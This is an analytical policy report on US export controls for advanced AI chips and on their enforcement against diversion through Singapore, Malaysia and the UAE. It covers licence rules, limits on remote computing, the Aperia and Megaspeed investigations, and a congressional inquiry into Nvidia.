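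BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed part of this gap a year later. It stopped using connection speed as a criterion and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Partly to prevent diversion, it also required licences for many more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but not for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. This gave smugglers a good reason to route chips through those four countries, where a sale that looked legitimate needed no licence.

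The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was meant to end this patchwork. It divided the world into tiers. Close allies could import computing power freely, most other countries could import a limited amount, and countries under an arms embargo could import almost none. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Smugglers would have gained less by moving to another hub, because most hubs would have faced similar limits.

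Chip companies and several partner governments objected strongly to the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the requirements stayed in the official regulations, although the agency responsible for them had said it would not apply them. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts were still valid. The confusion over Chinese subsidiaries was one result.

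When governments share enforcement, the others can continue if one loses interest. During these 18 months there was no other government to keep enforcing the American rules, and a Malaysian official who wanted to apply them would have had trouble finding out what they were.

### Licences for five countries

BIS published the replacement rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written the rule. Agencies seldom announce that others wrote their rules, so BIS was presumably telling the public that the White House had taken charge after recent reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling.

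The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips from the United States or another country to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of the five. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for countries such as those in the Middle East. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days' grace if they meet certain conditions.

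The licence requirement for Malaysia changes what prosecutors must prove. When no licence was needed, they had to show that a shipment to a Malaysian buyer was going somewhere else. Now an unlicensed delivery to that buyer can be an offence in itself, wherever the servers go next. A licensing officer can also ask why a property company needs graphics processors before they are shipped. But the officer will usually have only documents to go on, and a well-run front company will have convincing ones. A smuggler may also switch to a country the requirement doesn't cover. Mayrow's orders for Iran moved from Dubai to Malaysia within weeks, so the power to add countries quickly is important, but it helps only if officials in Washington notice the move and want to act on it.

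Companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American do not need the new licence for the five countries. The seller must report these transactions, monthly according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for one.

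The difference has a sound enforcement reason. If servers disappear from the American company's data centre, investigators can demand records from its head office, question its executives and fine it. They can do none of this directly to the Malaysian firm. But the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and governments in the region will probably take that into account when Washington asks for their help. The allegations in Tampa also suggest that an American address does not prove a company is honest. A smuggler who can hide the real owner behind an American parent company would qualify for the easier treatment.

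BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for advanced chips, or lowering their status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. A similar measure threatened in 2007, Country Group C, never took effect. This time, a licence requirement applied to five countries within days of the announcement, and BIS is threatening harsher measures. Dubai, the main hub in the Khan case, is not among the five.

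The heavier threats would be damaging to carry out. Malaysia tests and packages chips for American companies, so import restrictions could disrupt the industry that the United States is trying to protect. BIS will also find it hard to identify governments that tolerate evasion. If it judges by the number of known cases, it will punish governments that investigate evasion rather than those that never look for it.

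The rule also covers chip factories and packaging companies that work for outside designers. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and designers in countries subject to the licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this part of the rule, a Chinese designer could have set up a company in Singapore and ordered its own accelerators from a foreign factory.

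### Computing power that nobody ships

Until November, US export controls allowed a Chinese company to rent chips that it could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export under its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the customer sends in data and gets back results, without receiving the hardware or software.

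That was a reasonable position in 2009, when few people rented computers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Today, training an advanced model in a Malaysian data centre is about as useful to a Beijing company as training it at home, though the company risks losing access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get chips physically. Many lawyers doubted that BIS had clear authority over rentals. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize BIS to regulate foreigners' access to controlled goods over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026).

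The November rule instead attaches the condition to the hardware. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to deliver advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS decides on applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

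The licence requirement can also arise long after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 accelerators to serve local banks, loses those customers and rents the machines to a Chinese developer instead. The chips have not moved, but US rules can treat the change in end use as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the machines second-hand and never dealt with an American company. It also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, because the rule applies to the chips inside the server.

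BIS defines significant computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The formula excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip certain zeros.

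Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, according to the regulations' instructions for licence applicants, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. These would cost around $38 million at the $50,000 a chip in the reported order. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit for it is about 333 chips, or 42 servers.

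This cluster is small by current standards but still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 760 would take about five months to do the same. A cluster below the threshold can therefore support research and moderate commercial use, but would be slow to train a large model.

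The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so a much larger data centre can stay below it if most of its customers come from elsewhere. BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single whole, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. They could still use separate sites of 700 chips each. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but much less awkward for running a finished model, because each site can answer requests on its own. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites before the January deadline.

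Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat BIS relies on because it cannot switch off the servers they already have. The threat should work on a large operator that plans to expand and will want Nvidia's newer chips, but it is weak against a company that smugglers set up to fill one building with chips and rent them out until they wear out.

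Detection will be harder than with physical smuggling, because an inspector can see that a server is missing but not that its customer has changed. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and usage logs, and the customer on the contract may be a Singapore company whose owner is hard to trace. Unlike customs officers, the operator can see how much computing power each customer uses, but it earns money from the customer it would have to report.

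The legal basis may also face a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", understandably, since BIS had told the industry for years that such services were not exports. The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States that buy their chips from domestic suppliers, since it covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. If so, a Chinese company could face stricter limits when it rents chips in Johor than in Virginia, though American officials could search the building in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the Remote Access Security Act is meant to clarify American authority over foreigners' use of computers hosted in the United States.

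### Selling chips to China directly

The United States has relaxed its rules for some direct sales to China while tightening them for Southeast Asia. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above the limits.

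The conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to keep forbidden users from getting remote access. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a reseller in Singapore cannot use it to send its stock to Shanghai.

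Critics object that these sales undermine enforcement everywhere else. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that they create ambiguity and enforcement problems, and give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have. An H200 in Shenzhen used to be strong evidence of smuggling, but now it may have been sold under licence, and investigators need its serial number and sales history to find out. The sales also create a diplomatic problem, because Malaysian officials may reasonably ask why they should delay cargo and annoy their own companies to stop the sale of a chip that Nvidia can sell to China with Washington's permission.

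A supporter of the policy, quoted by ArentFox Schiff, replies that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who use American chips are less likely to build their software around Huawei's. Legal sales could also help enforcement, because a company that can buy H200s with a warranty has less reason to pay a smuggler, and the licence leaves a record of who received them. The control on rented computing power is compatible with this policy in principle, because BIS wants to approve the customer first in both cases.

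The argument about smuggling depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many buyers accept the conditions. Buyers who want Blackwell chips, or who work for the Chinese military, cannot buy legally and will keep looking for another route. The argument is stronger for H200s, but only if legal supply meets much of the demand, which the critics don't want. Neither side has a good answer for the official in Malaysia. The United States can defend selling some chips to China and blocking others, but it is asking foreign customs officers to enforce restrictions that it has already changed once and could change again.

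## How AI chips were diverted through Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) restated this in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* on 12 November, a week before the latest American chip rule took effect. The ministry added that companies should take foreign controls into account and that it did not condone using fraud to get around them. Malaysia goes further by requiring its own permit for American AI chips that leave the country. Officials in both countries have acted against suspected diverters, but under their own laws.

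Most of the cases are unfinished. By early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in the Singapore prosecutions, and neither Singapore nor the United States had announced charges against Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the largest controversy.

### The Aperia prosecutions

The main Singapore case concerns three related companies known as the Aperia Group. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the group's chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales of conspiring to defraud the server suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus. The three accused allegedly told the suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Early investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia.

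Prosecutors allege that a fourth defendant lied to Super Micro twice in November 2023, saying that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and lease them to other firms. That resembles one of the two smuggling routes CNAS thought most likely, in which a cloud-computing business serves as a front.

Aperia International allegedly passed on 917 servers, in 41 transactions, to two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. In mid-November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a man who had been a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). This brought the total charged to five people and six companies. The police have not disclosed which chips the servers held. If each server contained eight H100s, a common arrangement, there would be about 7,300 chips,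 nearly ten times the amount the November rule treats as significant computing power.

The police say the latest defendant had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. He is not accused of lying to Dell or Super Micro. Prosecutors are treating the servers rather like stolen goods, which lets them pursue a later buyer who never spoke to the original supplier. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000.

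Chua reports that the police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. These steps affect the people behind the companies as well as the companies themselves.

### Why the charge is fraud

None of the reported charges in the Aperia case is under Singapore's export law. That law's control list follows the international export control regimes, which have no known entry specifically for AI accelerators. Sending a server containing them to Malaysia, or even China, may therefore be legal in Singapore, depending on the server and its use.

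American law still affects the case indirectly. A supplier such as Dell asks who will use its servers partly because it could face penalties in the United States for selling them to the wrong customer. A buyer in Singapore who dishonestly gives a false answer can be guilty of fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove the lie, but not that the servers reached China or that an American rule prohibited the sale, so they could bring charges while the final destination was still unknown.

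But Singapore's fraud cases can cover only diversion that involves deceiving someone, and how often that happens depends largely on how many questions suppliers ask. If a dealer buys used servers from a seller who doesn't care where they go, and ships them to Shanghai under an accurate description, the dealer may have broken American law without lying or breaking any law in Singapore.

The charge also makes the supplier an important witness, because its emails and sales records show what the buyer said and what its staff knew. Two of the suppliers in this case are American companies, so the Singapore police may need evidence from the United States to prove an offence under Singapore law.

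Singapore stresses that it opened its investigation independently. AsiaOne reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which the government said had not come from another country. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) instead traces the case to American inquiries into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third countries. Both accounts could be partly right. The tip may well have been independent, but in January 2025 American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore charged the first three men the following month.

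Some of the suspicion came from billing figures, which made Singapore look like a much larger destination for chips than it was. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, Tan notes, but a minister told parliament that products physically delivered there represented less than one percent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest was billed to companies in Singapore but shipped elsewhere. Billing figures are therefore poor evidence of smuggling, though they show how many transactions go through Singapore on paper, with no goods for its customs officers to inspect.

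### Malaysia's permit and the airport seizures

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 traders have needed a permit to send high-performance chips of US origin out of the country, including chips in transit or transshipment. The government based the permit requirement on the catch-all clause of its Strategic Trade Act because the chips were not on the Malaysian control list. "US origin" presumably includes chips that American companies design but TSMC makes in Taiwan, since the requirement would otherwise not cover most high-performance chips.

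On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free zone of the country's main airport. The shipment's papers described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, and officials named neither. Customs valued them at 50 million ringgit (about $12.2 million), or roughly $407,000 a server and $51,000 a chip if each server held eight. The reported order for H100 servers that CNAS described had almost the same price per chip.

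The airport's customs director said the shipment was believed to be the work of a syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers in the same free zone. A Malaysian company that had helped with the October shipment was assisting investigators. These are only the attempts officials know about, and nobody has published an estimate of how many shipments got through.

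The seizures still show how much difference a local law can make. In 2004, Malaysian police could find no offence that covered the centrifuge parts from Shah Alam. In 2026, customs officers needed to establish only that the crates held American AI chips and that nobody had a permit to send them on. They could seize the servers before anyone had proved their destination or purpose.

The permit is less useful when nobody inspects the shipments. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, so officials have no reliable list of importers and can't easily tell when chips have left. Data centres also don't have to disclose their end users, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's rules for its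 cloud partners are stricter than Malaysian law in this respect. The partners must give Nvidia some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

Malaysian police have been investigating American allegations of chip diversion since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the trade ministry leads the investigation and that the police are working under the Strategic Trade Act with the customs service, the tax authority, the central bank and the communications regulator. The home minister called the investigation very complex and announced no findings. It has taken nineteen months so far, perhaps because the police have to trace goods and payments through several countries that have given them little information.

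### The Florida case

American investigators have an easier job when part of a scheme takes place in the United States. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa property company, and an electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips.

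The indictment describes four planned exports. The first two allegedly delivered 400 A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors say the group received more than $3.89 million from China. By the US measure of processing performance, the 400 A100s were equivalent to about 126 H100s, so this was a small operation compared with the sales alleged in Singapore.

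Ordinary sales to Thailand and Malaysia needed no American licence at the time, so prosecutors must show that the defendants knew the chips were going to China and used false information to hide it. American agents could look for that evidence in company files, messages and bank records in the United States. They could also stop a shipment without asking another government, but they could do little about the 400 chips that had already been shipped.

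This advantage disappears when a buyer in Singapore orders servers that another company builds in Asia. No American warehouse handles the goods, and the records and people may be in several countries. The United States faced these problems when it investigated Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company based in Singapore. According to Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, it was previously a Chinese gaming company called 7Road International, which had ties to state-backed investors. In a letter to the administration, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and other senators cited press reports that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024. American investigators want to know whether the company diverted any of them to China.

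The allegation could mean that Megaspeed sent servers to China without a licence. It could also mean that Megaspeed kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, which BIS had long told the industry was not an export. Or Megaspeed might have needed a licence to buy the chips, if its ultimate parent was in China. The US government has not said publicly which of these it suspects, beyond referring to diversion and possible export control violations.

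Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. Cheong reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its graphics processors and check its compliance, and that it says it cooperated with BIS inspections. A careful count could help show whether servers are missing, but not who used the remaining ones over the internet. A review the company commissioned will also carry less weight than an official one.

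The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) and the Singapore ministry's statement let readers compare the two main investigations.

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs start investigating Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | |
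| June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed and interviews its chief executive, Alice Huang | Police interview Huang on the same day and impound her passport |
| After June 2025 | Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation | Officials repeatedly ask for American help with Super Micro |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang and return her passport |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List | Investigation of the company and six other people continues |

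Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company for four months without Singapore knowing it, and their cooperation started late. The American statement describes the inspection as a joint effort with Singaporean law enforcement, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Both descriptions could be true, since Singaporean officers may have taken part in a visit that the company had agreed to.

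The police in Singapore had powers that BIS lacked. They kept Huang's passport for eight months because she did not live in Singapore and might not have returned for questioning. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. Cheong reports that Huang left Megaspeed in November 2023, but both governments describe her as its chief executive at the time of the inspection. Any supplier who relied on the company's public records to find out who ran it could have been misled.

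The police did not find enough evidence to charge her over the alleged false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. The other six people under investigation have not been in the country since February 2025, so the police cannot easily question them.

The ministry's account suggests why this case was harder to prosecute than Aperia's. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then been sent elsewhere, contrary to the declarations in Singapore. To prove that, the police needed records from the countries where the servers had started and ended up. In the Aperia case, prosecutors can point to 41 alleged transactions with two other companies as evidence that Aperia was not the end user, and much of that argument does not depend on finding the servers.

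BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, citing a risk that the technology would go to unauthorised users or uses (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). It did not have to meet the standard of a criminal court to do so. The listing also covered related companies, including two in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, which makes it harder for the group to keep buying through a subsidiary.

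Still, the listing came 17 months after the inspection. According to the joint statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records. Nvidia acted much faster, but its list did not bind other companies that might have had Nvidia servers to sell. The Entity List can stop more sellers, but it does not recover the servers Megaspeed already has.

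### The dispute over information

Singapore's complaint about American help concerns Super Micro and is narrower than some headlines suggested. The ministry says the company gave Singapore's police only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities on 7 July 2025, and since September the police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. The ministry says it has received "limited information or assistance" about the company. It does not accuse Washington of withholding everything it knows about Megaspeed.

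The US statement of 17 November describes the joint inspection but does not address this complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department referred to its announcement of charges against Super Micro's co-founder and two others. It adds that the company had not been charged.

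The criminal case may explain some of the silence. Prosecutors investigating people connected with a supplier may withhold its records from foreign police because a leak could warn suspects, and because American law restricts the sharing of some evidence gathered for a grand jury. The delay would be understandable, but it leaves Singapore without evidence for its own case. American and British intelligence agencies made a similar choice in 2003, when they told Malaysia about the Shah Alam factory only after the *BBC China* had been stopped.

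When asked on 24 November whether the United States had done enough to help, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said that Singapore had requested information and "not all of it was forthcoming". He also said the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", but gave no details. If Singapore agreed to more American inspections, this could solve part of the legal problem without making American export rules part of Singapore's law.

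On 1 December, Malaysia asked Washington for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of the customers. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to create its own records and check whether anyone later sends the chips elsewhere.

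The request is reasonable, but Malaysia could collect much of this information itself. Its customs service receives import declarations, and the government could require importers to register AI servers when they arrive. But a declaration may not specify which chips a server contains, and a new registration requirement would not identify servers already in the country. Nvidia and the server builders probably have the best records of those.

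Under the November rule, BIS will learn more about future buyers from licence applications and American companies' reports. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but officials can release information when they decide it is in the national interest. If Washington shared the list, it might reach a suspect. But if Washington kept it back, it would be asking Malaysian customs to look for missing servers without saying who is supposed to have them.

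Governments in the region have also had trouble communicating with one another. Singapore says it sought information from the countries the servers went to, which by its own account of the route include Malaysia. Yet Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. The police may have contacted one another informally, or Singapore's requests may have concerned other companies.

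Malaysian officials have also contradicted one another. On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. By then, the general police inquiry was 19 months old. On 19 November, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

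### Congress and the American investigation

Lawmakers are asking whether Nvidia influenced the investigation of Megaspeed, one of its customers. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributed the pause to prosecutors. The joint statement does not mention a pause and says only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection.

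*Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites a Commerce official who said Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. According to the official, Nvidia told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said the company could communicate with them. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

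These accounts don't establish that Nvidia caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to hold back while they build a criminal case, because separate interviews can interfere with it. Nvidia also had a legitimate reason to talk to investigators who had requested its records. But a company that has sold billions of dollars' worth of chips to a suspect is not a neutral witness, and a message that the agency's head has approved the contact could pressure junior staff. The important evidence is who decided on the pause, when, and what reason they gave.

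Members of both parties are trying to find out. On 11 November, the senators asked the administration to preserve its records. The next day, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) announced that three Republican House chairmen had asked Kessler to appear before Congress, along with Nvidia's former chief executive and its general counsel. A week later, House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask whether the department had let Nvidia interfere and to request documents by 1 December.

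Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since given an interview to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) on 2 December. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company as a witness. Such a subpoena does not mean that prosecutors suspect Nvidia of a crime. None of the inquiries has published a final finding.

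Congress can question Kessler and demand the department's files, which no foreign parliament could do. That is an advantage of having one accountable agency in charge. But lawmakers acted only after press reports in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the alleged intervention. If BIS did stop pursuing the company for a bad reason, Singapore could continue its fraud inquiry but could not enforce American export controls.

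### The hub governments' case

Singapore and Malaysia argue that they should enforce their own laws and keep their ports open to honest trade. Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not enforce America's controls but did not want companies to use it to evade them. Anwar similarly described Malaysia as "a trading nation" that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules.

This position is legally sound, because no equivalent of Resolution 1540 covers AI chips. The American controls reflect a policy towards China that Singapore and Malaysia did not help make and need not share.

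Singapore and Malaysia have a strong practical reason to cooperate with Washington, because local enforcement protects their own access to chips, whether or not their officials agree with the aim of the controls. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that securing access to leading technology was in the national interest. American suppliers may refuse to sell to a country they regard as a smuggling route, and the US government can require licences for all sales to it. Both governments therefore have more reason to act against embarrassing cases than to look for diversion that nobody in Washington has noticed.

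The uncertainty has already hurt Malaysia's economy. Data centres made up 43.9 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021, according to Teoh. Banking executives told Teoh in November that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, with delays expected to last up to six months. Shares in YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia cloud partner, fell by an eighth in a week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed.

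The restrictions burden honest operators as well as suspected diverters. On 18 November, the day before the American rule took effect, Malaysia was still seeking official details about its licensing requirements and its treatment of data-centre services, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said the government would pass the details to all 117 approved data-centre projects once it received them. A bank could not sensibly judge a loan for a new data centre without knowing whether the chips would arrive or which customers could rent them.

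But some of the boom came from renting American chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them, which benefited Malaysian landlords, banks and power companies. That business may have been legal, so it does not make Malaysia responsible for smuggling. However, the stalled projects do not all result from efforts to catch smugglers, because some would have relied on Chinese customers whose access the United States now wants to restrict even when the servers stay where their owners said they would.

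## The UAE: a former diversion concern with easier access to chips

On 10 July 2026, the United States let the UAE's government and two Emirati AI companies buy advanced AI chips without licences. Four months later, it began requiring licences for the same chips in Singapore and Malaysia. The UAE has the longest record of the three as a diversion risk. Khan's associates shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai, and buyers for Iran and Pakistan kept using companies in the UAE after it passed an export control law in 2007.

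A *trusted destination* is a place where at least some buyers can receive controlled goods without a licence for each sale, because the exporting government expects them not to divert the goods. The government may base this expectation on evidence about the buyers and local enforcement, or on good relations with the destination's government. In the UAE's case, the good relations are much better documented than the reliability of buyers and enforcement.

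### What is known and what is suspected

In its October 2023 rule, BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to the UAE, among other countries. *Trump’s AI thaw*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR, explains that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had built close technology ties with Chinese firms, and that Washington feared the chips would end up in China.

Much of the concern was about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List because of its links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 denied wrongdoing, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

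G42's business ties to China are well documented, but they are not evidence that it sent chips there. In January 2025, Reuters cited an unnamed person saying that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. No publicly known prosecution or official finding names a company that moved chips to China from the UAE. The five American prosecutions that EconoTimes surveyed in December 2026 describe transit points in Southeast Asia.

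There is therefore much less evidence of diversion through the UAE than through Singapore and Malaysia. That may be partly because the licence requirement deterred smugglers, who could usually avoid it by going through Malaysia instead. It is also possible that nobody looked very hard in the UAE. Either way, a clean record while licences were required is weak evidence of what will happen once they are not.

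G42 could also help Chinese companies without sending them hardware, by renting them computing power or failing to keep intruders out of its data centres.

### From the licence requirement to the Abu Dhabi campus

According to ECFR, the 2023 rule effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and delayed major projects, while Chinese suppliers offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. But the rule was not a complete ban. The National (2024) reported in October that Core42, a G42 cloud computing company, would offer H100s in the UAE. A Core42 executive told the newspaper that the company had to deal with both Emirati and American rules.

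The Trump administration changed course in May 2025 by signing an AI cooperation framework with the UAE. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes plans to sell hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi and Emirati buyers and to build the largest AI data centre outside the United States in Abu Dhabi. It calls these plans a gamble that the revenue and the chance to compete with Chinese suppliers would outweigh a greater risk of the technology reaching American adversaries. G42 was to receive far more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

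The US administration reportedly left G42 out of the first group of approved buyers, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025). G42 replied that it had the procedures to house and own the most advanced chips safely. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in November.

G42 said a set of safeguards called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern its use of the chips. It had developed the safeguards itself, and said they were approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The planned campus would have a capacity of five gigawatts, more than three times that of all Malaysia's data centres in late 2026. If the United States has misjudged G42, the consequences could be much larger than those of any smuggling case so far.

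### What the July rule changed

Until July 2026, US export rules placed the UAE in country groups D:3 and D:4, which face restrictions on goods related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. BIS then moved it to A:5, which is mostly close allies. Exporters can send many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without individual licences, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

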